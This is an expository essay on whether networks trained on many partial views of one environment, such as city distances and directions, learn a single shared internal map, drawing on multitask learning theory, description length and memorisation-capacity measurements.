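# Why training on many partial views of one environment should produce a shared internal representation of its state

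## Latent states, partial views and three ways to store the answers

A neural network can learn to answer many kinds of question about one environment, such as a map, a board game or a physical system, without receiving a description of that environment. Researchers disagree about whether such a network stores a vast number of separate answers or something closer to an internal map, from which it works out each answer. Large language models raise the same question on a bigger scale, since their training text consists of countless partial descriptions of one world. Melanie Mitchell describes both positions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls text a projection of the world and says that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the models'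 success to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Unclear vocabulary is part of the trouble. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. A small artificial example helps define the terms.

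### Cities without coordinates

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map and gave each one a random code. Park then trained a network on lines of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities, and `cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_0123,c_4567)=TRUE`, which means that the segment joining the first two cities crosses the segment joining the other two. A third kind gives the compass direction from one city to another, and Park used seven kinds in all. The text contains no coordinates, and a city's random code carries no information about its location.

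Here the coordinates are the *latent state*, the facts about an environment that determine the right answers but never appear in the input. A *task* is a kind of question about the latent state, such as the distance between two cities. A *view* is one observation or answer that reveals part of the latent state.

Each of these views leaves some facts about the map undetermined. Rotating or mirroring the whole map does not change any distances, so distance answers alone cannot determine which way is north. Compass answers determine north but not scale, because they stay the same if the map doubles in size. Whether two lines cross stays the same even if the map is stretched more in one direction than another. Together, distances and directions determine almost everything except the origin of the coordinates.

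### What happens inside the network

Park's network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained by next-token prediction. At each position in a line of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next (a token here is a single character), and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the character that actually comes next. The network answers the distance question by predicting the 7, the 6 and the 9 after the equals sign. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a transformer processes a token. The network first converts the token into a list of numbers. Attention layers then add information from earlier tokens to the list, other layers process the accumulated information, and the network computes the probabilities from the final list. The numbers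 the network computes along the way are its *activations*. Park's network has six blocks of these layers, with 128 numbers per token in each.

This procedure never mentions a map, so researchers have to look for one in the network's activations. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a fact from activations, and a *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum of them. Park fitted linear probes for the two coordinates on 3,250 cities and tested them on another 1,250. An *intervention* is an edit to the activations, made to test whether the outputs change to match the edited state.

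### Three ways to get the answers right

A network that answers its training questions perfectly might be using a *lookup table*, which stores each answer, or each small group of answers, separately. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that passes for intelligent by looking up its responses in a gigantic table. In a table for the cities, the entry for c_0865 and c_4879 would be 769, and that entry would have no bearing on any other pair. A pure table would have no answer for more than nine in ten pairs of cities, because there are nearly 13 million pairs and Park's training set has a million distance questions.

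A *per-task state* does better. It encodes the latent state separately for each task, for example with one map for distances and an unrelated one for compass directions. Both maps give correct answers for new pairs, so accuracy on new questions does not reveal the duplication. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call the general pattern "fractured" representation, in which a network uses disconnected pieces to handle the same concept in different contexts. Their example is a network with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. Learning a better way to add in calculus would not improve the network's addition in physics.

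A *shared state* encodes the latent state once and uses that encoding for every task. If s(A) is the encoding of city A, the network computes distance as R₁(s(A), s(B)) and direction as R₂(s(A), s(B)), where R₁ and R₂ are *readouts*, the parts of the network that turn an encoded state into the answer for one task. A per-task state uses a different encoding for each task, s₁ for distance and s₂ for direction, and no simple rule turns one into the other. A lookup table stores the answers without encoding the state.

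The last two solutions differ in how they handle new information. For example, a new city's distances to three known cities that do not lie on one line fix its position. A network that stores this position in a shared state can also answer compass questions about the new city, but the distances don't help a network with a separate compass map answer them. Real networks may combine these solutions. Beckmann and Queloz stress that elaborate mechanisms and crude memorised shortcuts coexist within one model.

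### How to tell whether a state is shared

Correct answers alone don't show that a model represents the state of its environment, so useful tests examine the model's internals. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

The weakest of them is decoding, which requires that a probe can recover the state from the activations. Park defines a learned world representation this way, as the existence of a probe that approximately recovers every city's attributes. A network with per-task states would pass, since each of its maps contains the coordinates. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A sufficiently powerful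 probe could do the geometry itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Li and colleagues add that the state should not be available through an equally simple function of the input or of the output. The cities meet both conditions, because their codes are random and a single distance does not contain a pair of coordinates. A task whose output was a city's longitude would violate the second condition.

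Successful decoding doesn't show whether the tasks use one encoding or several. One test is to fit a probe on activations recorded during distance questions and apply it to activations recorded during compass questions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran a stronger version of this test on transformers that had each learned two variants of the board game Othello with different rules. They used probes fitted on one game to edit the board state during the other, and the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the other game's own probes. This held even for a pair of games whose probe directions were only moderately similar (about 0.67, where 1 means identical). Testing whether an encoding works across tasks is therefore a better way to judge sharing than comparing probe directions.

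The most demanding test is to edit the model's activations so that they place a city a thousand kilometres further north. If the model uses one shared map, the city's distances to other cities should change, some compass answers should flip, some lines should cross that did not cross before, and all of these new answers should fit the same new position. An edit that changes the distance answers but not the compass answers suggests separate maps.

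*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives a small example in which the state is uncertain. The transformers, with about 4,000 weights each, train on triplets of symbols that represent a cause and two effects in shuffled order. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, one observed effect makes the odds on the cause 4 to 1, two effects that agree make them 16 to 1, and two that disagree bring them back to even. The network needs to encode this *posterior*, the probability of each possible latent state given the evidence so far. Mohammadpour and Franke found such an encoding, and when they edited it, the predictions for the related variables shifted in line with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

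### Some hard cases

Probes sometimes do better than chance on an untrained network, as they do with board games. A list of moves determines the position on the board, and random weights scramble that information without destroying it, so part of the probe's success reflects the input. Li and colleagues suggest using a randomly chosen network as a control, so that only improvement over the control counts as evidence of learning. They also give a case where the input contains nearly everything. Floris Takens proved that if a system has an n-dimensional state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of that state. A network that merely stored those readings side by side could look as if it had reconstructed the system. The city example doesn't have this problem, because random weights applied to random codes cannot reveal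 where an unfamiliar city is.

A table indexed by the state itself is harder to classify as either a lookup table or a shared state. For example, a tic-tac-toe program might work out the current board and then look up the legal moves for that board. It seems right to describe this program as having a state with a memorised readout. Different move orders that reach the same board lead to the same entry, unlike in a table of move sequences, and if several tasks use the same board as their index, the program passes the decoding and sharing tests. It also passes the editing test as long as the edited board has an entry. The memorisation shows only when an edit produces a state that the table lacks, such as a city moved to an empty stretch of ocean in a map task. An argument for shared encodings can therefore be correct about a network whose readouts are still memorised.

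A probe may also decode a state that no output uses. Li and colleagues describe this possibility abstractly, with activations that split into two parts, one of which contains the state while the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. Experiments have found similar cases. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found in 2020 that sentence encoders can pick up linguistic properties that their main task does not need. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects, and reports that final-layer activations at the objects' positions reveal the count accurately but have no influence on the answer. It also reports that middle-layer activations at those positions influence the answer, although they reveal the count only weakly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that linear probes recover many of the relevant variables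 in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but that removing the directions the probes identify does about as little damage as removing random ones. A state of this kind fails the editing test and does not support the idea that the network answers questions by consulting a map.

### A state is not a model of change

Cities stay in place, while the state of a game board or pendulum changes, and a network might represent a pendulum's current position without being able to predict the next one. Mitchell borrows a spectrum of models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map ranks above a lookup table and can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. A simulator adds the ability to answer what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li and colleagues deliberately restrict their definition to the map-like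 part, whereas *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reserves "latent world model" for systems that also update their state over time.

A network can encode the current state accurately and still predict later states poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if its encoding preserves the full state and its prediction of the next encoding matches the encoding of what actually happens next. In a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, they kept the encoding perfect and added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state exactly, but the controller's performance fell. They also found trained systems whose internal predictions went wrong within a few steps but which still earned high rewards, because other parts of the network compensated for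 the errors. The decoding, sharing and editing tests concern the state at one moment, so a network can pass them all and still predict poorly.

### What "should" means

The claim that training on many views *should* produce a shared state can mean that a shared state has advantages. A network that shares a state across tasks may need fewer examples, and one set of coordinates takes fewer bits to store than millions of distances. These advantages do not show that every successful network has a shared state, or that training will produce one.

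It can also mean that competence requires a shared state, so that any network that performs well enough must have one. Park quotes a related idea, the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that fewer representations are competent for many tasks than for a few. This is hard to dispute, since any representation that solves seven tasks also solves any three of them. But adding tasks need not reduce the number of competent representations to one. A complete lookup table can answer any finite list of questions, and a set of per-task states can answer new questions too, so adding tasks rules out neither. Theorems about good predictors and good agents belong under this reading, and what they prove depends on the premises that exclude such alternatives. Often they show only that the information must be present, not that the network encodes it once.

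Finally, it can mean that training tends to find a shared state among all the solutions that fit. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) examines a related question, the conditions under which networks recover, in a non-trivial way, the latent variables behind their data. An answer needs some account of which solutions training tends to find, such as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency towards simple functions among those that fit the data. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by ordinary gradient-based training. The evolved network had a fairly unified internal organisation, while the conventionally trained one was fractured. This is a reason for caution, because it shows that training can miss a tidier solution even when one exists. However, a single picture is weak evidence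 about large models, and Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis.

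## Why pooling tasks lets a network learn from fewer examples

The best understood advantage of a shared state is that the network needs less training data. In Park's city example, distance and compass questions can both improve the coordinates of a shared map, whereas separate maps must each be learned from one task's questions alone. Machine learning researchers have studied this advantage since the 1990s, mostly under the name multitask learning.

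### Extra labels on the same data

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared networks that learn one task with networks that learn several through a single hidden layer, the units between the input and the outputs. One experiment used simulated pictures of a road, each reduced to a row of 32 pixels, and the main task was to choose a steering direction. Caruana added eight outputs, such as the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two, and trained all nine together. The steering error was 16% below that of the best single-task network and 28% below the single-task average. Both kinds of network trained on the same pictures, so the improvement required no extra images.

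Extra outputs could help even if their labels carried no useful information, for instance by adding noise to training, which sometimes improves a network. To test this, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the pictures. Each extra task kept the same overall mix of labels but lost its connection with the road, and the benefit disappeared. The extra tasks also did not help merely by using up spare capacity, because multitask networks larger than all the single-task networks combined still did better.

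If two tasks both depend on where the centre of the road is, and their labels contain independent errors, training on both averages out some of the errors. The network therefore estimates the centre better than it would from either task alone. A feature may also be hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another. When the network trains on both, it can learn the feature from the second task and then use it for the first.

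### Where a + b/n comes from

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, Baxter (2011) turned this intuition into a theorem for a network with one shared representation and a separate readout for each of n tasks. The number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a is the number needed to learn a readout and b is the number needed to learn the representation.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that the representation has b adjustable weights, that each readout has a of them, and that each weight can take k values. There are then k^(b + na) possible networks. Consider a bad one, whose error rate averages ε over the tasks. The probability that it nevertheless answers m examples of every task correctly is at most e^(−εmn). Training can reliably exclude all the bad networks only if the examples outweigh the number of candidates,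 which requires εmn to exceed (b + na) ln k. Dividing by εn gives

m > (a + b/n) × (ln k)/ε.

Each readout learns only from its own task's examples, but the shared representation learns from the examples of all n tasks, so each task has to supply only about 1/n of the examples needed to learn it. Baxter's proof also covers continuous weights and noisy labels, where the same division by n applies.

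With a = 10 and b = 1,000, and leaving out the constant (ln k)/ε, the numbers are as follows.

| Tasks | Examples per task, shared | Total, shared | Total, learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

Each task always needs at least 10 examples, because the network still has to learn that task's readout. Once it has learned the representation, a new task of the same kind also needs only about 10.

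How much pooling saves depends heavily on whether the representation or the readouts are harder to learn. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a short paper written in the mid-1990s, puts the gain at roughly (a + b)/(a + b/n), which is always between 1 and n. If the figures above are swapped, so that each readout needs 1,000 examples and the representation needs 10, pooling a hundred tasks saves about 1%. The city example is a favourable case, because a map of 5,075 cities has 10,150 coordinates, while the formula that turns two positions into a distance is short. Pooling seven tasks there could cut the examples needed per task nearly sevenfold.

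These upper bounds concern the average error over all the tasks, so a few tasks could still have high error. For representations made of yes-or-no features, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form.

In a small experiment in the earlier paper, the inputs were strings of ten bits with between one and four 1s, and the answer to every task depended only on the number of 1s, which is the latent state. A network trained on one task generalised perfectly to new strings, but its representation did not separate strings with two, three and four 1s, because that task gave them all the same answer. After training on 13 tasks, with only 31 examples of each, the representation separated all four counts cleanly.

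### Tasks have to cover the latent state

Baxter assumed that the tasks are a random sample from some larger population. Under that assumption alone, error on a new task in some cases falls only as the number of training tasks grows, however many examples each one has. This poorly describes situations like Park's, with a handful of tasks and plenty of data for each. In 2020 two groups of researchers avoided this limit by adding a condition on the tasks, which they called task diversity.

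The condition is easiest to see in a linear model, such as the one Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) analysed in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*. An input consists of d numbers, and each of r latent variables is a weighted sum of them. The answer to a task is a weighted sum of the latent variables, plus noise, so a readout is a list of r weights.

For a similar model, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved that the error on a new task scales as dr/(n₁T) + r/n₂, where T is the number of training tasks, n₁ is the number of examples of each, and n₂ is the number of examples of the new task. Learning the new task from scratch gives d/n₂ instead. If d = 1,000 and r = 10, and we ignore constants and logarithms, getting the error down to 0.1 from scratch takes about 10,000 examples. If the network has already learned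 from 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each, the first term is only 0.01, and about 100 examples of the new task bring the total to 0.11. Because the first term is divided by n₁T, every example of every training task helps the network learn the representation.

Pooling works only if the tasks together depend on every part of the latent state. Suppose there are two latent variables, u and v, and the training tasks are to predict 2u, −u and u/2. A network that encodes u correctly can get every answer right, whatever it encodes in place of v. More examples of these tasks would not help, because v has no effect on any of the answers. If a new task is to predict u + v, the network has to learn v from that task's own examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the general case, in which the training tasks leave one direction of the latent space unused, and point out that no method can then recover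 the full representation.

The theorems measure the diversity of the tasks with a number, ν. Each direction in the space of latent variables has an average squared weight across the tasks, and ν is the smallest of these averages. In the example above, ν is zero because no task gives v any weight. If 99 tasks out of 100 ask for u and one asks for v, ν is 0.01, and if the tasks are evenly split, it is 0.5. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extended the idea to non-linear networks and found that the part of the error bound that comes from the representation is multiplied by 1/ν. With the same total number of examples, the lopsided set of tasks therefore makes that part fifty times larger than the even split does, because nearly all of its examples cover only u.

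Even good coverage does not guarantee that a network encodes u and v themselves, because a network that encoded u + v and u − v could answer all the same questions. We need stronger assumptions to determine which variables a network recovers.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these results assume that a good shared representation exists and that the learner is looking for one. Tripuraneni and colleagues explicitly assume that the true representation is among the candidates the learner searches. Their learner fits a single representation with one readout per task, so it cannot choose a separate encoding for each task. In effect, the theorems compare a learner that has to share a representation with one that cannot, while an ordinary network can do either. The theorems show that sharing reduces the number of examples needed, but they leave open whether ordinary training finds the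 shared solution.

There has been some encouraging progress on that question in models much simpler than a transformer. Du and colleagues also analysed a linear representation with as many dimensions as there are training tasks, which leaves room for a separate feature for each task. They penalised large weights, as in weight decay, instead of limiting the representation's size. Pooling still reduced the number of examples needed, provided that the tasks depended on only a few underlying directions. Finding the best shared representation is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. But Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that in their linear model every local minimum of a suitably penalised training error lies close to the true representation, so there are no bad local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in.

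In one experiment, Caruana used ordinary training to teach small networks two tasks. Each task had two equally good solutions, but only one solution suited both tasks. The networks had enough room to solve the tasks separately, yet they usually learned the shared solution. When Caruana changed one task so that training strongly favoured the solution that suited only that task, the other task usually ended up with a separate solution too, although the shared one would have served it equally well.

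Another network learned 120 tasks of the form "if A is above ½, output B, otherwise output C", with A, B and C drawn from six variables. Tasks with more variables in common relied more on the same hidden units, and tasks with none in common tended to use different ones. The network had only 64 hidden units, so some sharing was unavoidable, but the sharing followed the relationships between tasks even though the training data didn't label any tasks as related.

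### When sharing gets in the way

The main objection to this argument is that shared representations cause interference. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, illustrate it with a 1975 experiment by the psychologist L. H. Shaffer. After a little practice, people could repeat spoken words aloud while typing words they saw on a page. But even after long practice, they found it virtually impossible to type the spoken words while reading the written ones aloud. Both pairs of tasks involve the same senses and responses. Musslick and colleagues favour the explanation that the first pair uses separate representations, one for the sounds of words and one for their spelling. In the second pair, both tasks need both representations, but for different words.

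Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) reproduced the effect in small networks in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*. They trained each network on nine tasks, one at a time, and then tested it on two tasks at once. The more the tasks had depended on the same input features, the more similar their representations became, and the worse the network did on the test. For a simplified network, they derived a formula for the trade-off between learning speed and multitasking, t² ∝ Q/M, where t is the number of training steps, M is the number of separate groups of outputs, and Q is the number of tasks the network can perform at the same time. With nine output groups, a network that can perform nine tasks at once takes three times as long to train as a network that can perform one.

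This is a serious problem for a brain or a robot that has to act on several things at once. It matters less for the argument about maps, because Park's network handles one question per line of text, so the distance and compass readouts can use the same coordinates without interfering with each other.

Interference during training is a bigger worry. Caruana found cases of it in a network that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of dying. Adding an extra output, trained on the same outcome with a different measure of error, cut mistakes by 11% when the network picked out the safest tenth of patients. For the safest half, mistakes rose by 2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Caruana also reports artificial problems in which adding tasks makes performance worse. Baxter's theorem does not rule this out, because it gives only an upper limit on the number of examples needed.

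Caruana's more damaging criticism concerns the size of the representation. Baxter's calculation keeps b fixed as tasks are added, but in Caruana's experiments the best results usually required a larger hidden layer when there were more tasks. If every new task adds another 1,000 to b, then b/n stays at 1,000 and the saving disappears. The formula therefore predicts a saving only to the extent that new tasks use a state the network already encodes. Questions about a fixed map meet this condition well, unlike a collection of unrelated tasks.

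*One Network Fits All?* reports that a single network can still learn several very different tasks together if the codes that specify which task to perform have a simple structure, such as well-separated clusters. It also proves that learning many tasks jointly can be hard even when each of them is easy. A network that learns from a mixture has to work out which task it faces as well as how to do it, a problem that separate networks avoid.

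Separation is therefore the better choice when tasks must run simultaneously or depend on different facts. It also adds little error when data is plentiful, because error is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 100,000 examples of each task, the hundred tasks in the table above would have an error of about 1% if learned separately and 0.02% if learned together. That difference of about one percentage point is too small to push training strongly toward either solution. Park's million distance questions amount to about a hundred per map coordinate, which by this estimate is ample for a map used only for distance. If a network with that much data still ends up with one map for all seven tasks, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason.

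## When one shared state is shorter than many stored answers

Sharing also saves space, and unlike the saving in examples, this advantage does not fade as data accumulates. A million stored distances take up far more space than the coordinates of 5,075 cities, and seven sets of coordinates take up more space than one. If training tends to find compact solutions, it should produce a single shared set of coordinates rather than a table of distances or seven separate sets.

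### A code in two parts

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length as a way to measure compactness. As *Computational Mechanics* summarises it, the best model minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Bob already has the questions, and Alice has to send him the answers. She first sends a model θ, which takes L(θ) bits, and then whatever Bob needs to get from the model's predictions to the right answers. The total is

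L(θ) − log₂ Q(answers | questions, θ),

where Q is the probability that the model gives to the right answers. An answer costs nothing if the model gives it probability 1, one bit if the model gives it probability ½, and ten bits if the model gives it probability 1/1,024. A lookup table puts the whole cost into the first term. A crude model has a small first term but pays for its mistakes in the second.

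The argument for a shared state then runs as follows.

1. Among the solutions that a network could reach, training tends to find those with a short total description.
2. The answers follow from a latent state that takes far fewer bits than the answers do.
3. The network can store this state and its readouts compactly, and can run the readouts within its layers.
4. Therefore training tends to find a solution that encodes the state once and uses it for every task.

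### The cities in bits

Suppose each coordinate and each distance takes 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 values, and each readout takes 10,000 bits. These are round figures, and Park's map, with a grid of tenths of a degree, would need 11 or 12 bits per coordinate.

The map stores two 10-bit coordinates for each of 5,075 cities, which takes 101,500 bits, or 111,500 with a distance readout. The cities form 12,875,275 pairs, so a table of all their distances requires about 129 million bits, more than a thousand times as many.

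However, a table only has to contain the answers in the training data, so it is shorter than the map when the data set is small. The map and its readout take as much space as 111,500 / 10 = 11,150 stored distances. Each distance involves two cities, so the map becomes shorter than the table once each city has appeared about 4.4 times on average. In Park's million distance questions, each city appears nearly 400 times.

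The break-even point rises if the map is imprecise. If rounding errors in the coordinates mean that each distance needs a 2-bit correction, the map saves only 8 bits per answer and becomes shorter than the stored answers once there are about 13,900 of them.

With seven tasks, it also matters whether there is one map or several. In the table below, each task has a million training answers. A numerical answer takes 10 bits, one of eight compass directions takes 3, and true or false takes 1.

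| Solution | Distance only | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the training answers | 10,000,000 bits | 45,000,000 bits |
| One map per task | 111,500 bits | 780,500 bits |
| One shared map | 111,500 bits | 171,500 bits |

Many answers per city favour a map over a table, even with a single task. The advantage of one map over several comes from having many tasks, because each additional task adds 10,000 bits with a shared map and 111,500 with a map of its own. More questions about distance would lengthen the table but leave the difference between one map and seven at 609,000 bits.

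An existing map also reduces the advantage of memorising answers for other tasks. Suppose the data contains only 20,000 compass answers. A table of them takes 60,000 bits, less than the 111,500 needed for a new map and a readout. But if the network already has a map for distances, it needs to add only the 10,000-bit readout. A shared map is therefore the shortest solution for both tasks together, even though a table is shortest for the compass task alone.

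The relative saving, like the saving in examples, depends on how long the readouts are. If each readout took 100,000 bits instead of 10,000, seven maps would take 1.4 million bits and a shared map 0.8 million, a ratio of less than two.

### Answers with no short summary

The argument fails if the answers don't follow from something compact. If the distances were random numbers, no map could reproduce them, and a table would be the shortest description. Many real-world facts are close to this case. A list of capital cities is hard to shorten, because knowing the capital of France does not help to work out the capital of Peru.

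When tasks are unrelated, one shared state is no shorter than separate states, even if each task has a compact state of its own. For example, combining the positions of cities with their rulers' family trees saves nothing.

### The architecture as a language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The usual way to address this is to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, because changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes, provided that the class of models can express any computation. The constant can still be large compared with a finite data set. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, acknowledges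 the standard criticism that a suitable choice of language can make almost anything count as simple.

A neural network's architecture serves as the language. A transformer can express a map that all seven tasks use because it sends every question through the same weights, whereas an architecture with a separate sub-network for each task cannot.

A change of description language would have to add about 129 million bits to the map to make the full distance table shorter, but a shift of only 609,000 bits would make seven maps shorter than one. The case for a map over a table is therefore much less sensitive to the architecture than the case for a single map over seven.

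### Short descriptions that take too long to run

A short program may take many steps to run, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Musat notes that networks of bounded depth cannot carry out every computation. Applying the same layers repeatedly removes this limit, as does letting the model write intermediate tokens before its answer.

For example, a list of links between neighbouring points completely describes a network of paths. Given the end of a ten-link path, a program can find its start by looking up the previous point ten times. A transformer with six blocks that does one lookup per block can follow only six of those links. It needs a longer description that stores more of the answer, such as a label on each point identifying its path.

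The cities are an easy case because computing a distance from two positions takes only a few operations. But a given network may be unable to use the shortest description of an environment, and the argument then applies only to the descriptions it can use.

### Room for tables

A network might also have to use a map because it lacks the capacity to store a table. Two groups have measured this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate exactly. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (adjustable weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and increased the amount of data until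 the stored total stopped growing. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8.

Later figures are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter in a small set of weights added to an existing model, and notes that this may be an underestimate.

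Morris and colleagues also measured networks of the same width as Park's with four and eight blocks, which could store about 4 million and 7 million bits respectively. If the capacity of Park's six-block network lies between these, it can't store a million distances at 10 bits each, let alone the 45 million bits of answers for all seven tasks. But seven separate maps would take up less than a fifth of its capacity. Limited capacity can therefore explain why this network does not memorise its training answers, but not why it would use one map instead of seven.

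Large models can store much more. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. It could store the complete table of city distances a hundred times over. But large models also train on far more data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. Such a model cannot memorise everything, but it has room for tables covering any particular small subject, so capacity alone doesn't determine how it represents a map or a board game.

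### Whether training favours simple functions

The most doubtful premise is that training finds short descriptions. The usual training objective measures only the length of the second part of the code, which encodes the errors. Apart from optional penalties on large weights, such as weight decay, it does not penalize the length of the model. Any preference for short models has to come from the network and the training method.

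Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that neural networks with random weights are much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times, recorded which function it computed each time, and estimated each function's complexity K from how well a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers. A function's probability fell with its complexity, roughly as 2^(−K).

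The exponential drop in probability matters because complex functions are so numerous. Ten more bits of complexity mean about a thousand times as many functions, so complex functions will dominate unless each is about a thousand times less likely. To test whether the strength of this preference for simplicity affects learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. The altered networks still favoured simple functions enormously, but they did much worse than the original networks on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

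*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews further evidence that common architectures favour simple functions. This preference helps only when the data is simple in the same sense, and according to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), it probably hurts on more random data. The preference can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that constructed data sets on which it prevents transformers from learning from noisy examples. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a review of the theory of prediction by short programs, casts doubt on the idea that any of this reflects an objective kind of simplicity. On its account, a neural network has restrictive built-in assumptions, as every learning method must.

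Mingard's experiments measure the complexity of a function, meaning the answers a network gives to all possible inputs. A table of training answers and a map give different answers to new questions, so a preference for simple functions can favour the map. But seven accurate maps and one accurate map give the same answers to every question. They are the same function, so a preference for simple functions cannot explain why a network would learn one shared map rather than seven separate ones.

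### Counting the weights instead

A measure that does distinguish them must depend on the weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, provides one for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. As ε shrinks, the fraction of settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. Picking out a region that takes up a fraction p of the whole takes log₂(1/p) bits, so specifying the model to within this tolerance takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. With n examples, the data can justify a tolerance no finer than about 1/n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-part code exists whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true probabilities, is λ log n plus smaller terms.

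In the simplest case, a weight that must have a precise value adds ½ to λ, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. With a million examples, each precise number therefore takes ½ log₂ 1,000,000, or about 10 bits, which is the figure assumed above for a coordinate. Seven unrelated maps require the network to fix seven times as many numbers as one. Picking at random among all the accurate weight settings would almost always give a network with the shared map, because far more settings produce it than produce seven separate maps.

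Urdshals and colleagues checked this measure on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser values until the models' error rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, the estimated λ had a nearly perfect linear relationship with how much rounding a model could withstand (R² = 0.98). The estimates are sensitive to the settings used to compute them. More importantly, the result shows that λ measures compressibility, not that training minimises λ. λ rose as training went on. The two-part code predicts this rise for a model that is still learning, but the rise does not show whether the model could have learned the same things in fewer bits.

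Weight decay may also push a network toward one shared map. Musat studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights with limited precision, and proved that the smallest total weight needed to compute a function grows in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A network with six redundant maps would not reach that minimum. But training may not reach it either, and the theorem does not cover Park's transformer, which does not repeat its layers.

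### Predicting when a network will switch

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-part code more directly by using it to predict which solution a network would learn. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape was a better but more complex one. Under this code, a network should rely on colour when examples are few, because learning shapes takes too many bits, and switch to shape once its better predictions save more bits than learning it requires. In another version, small watermarks allowed still better predictions, but only if the network learned many arbitrary patterns.

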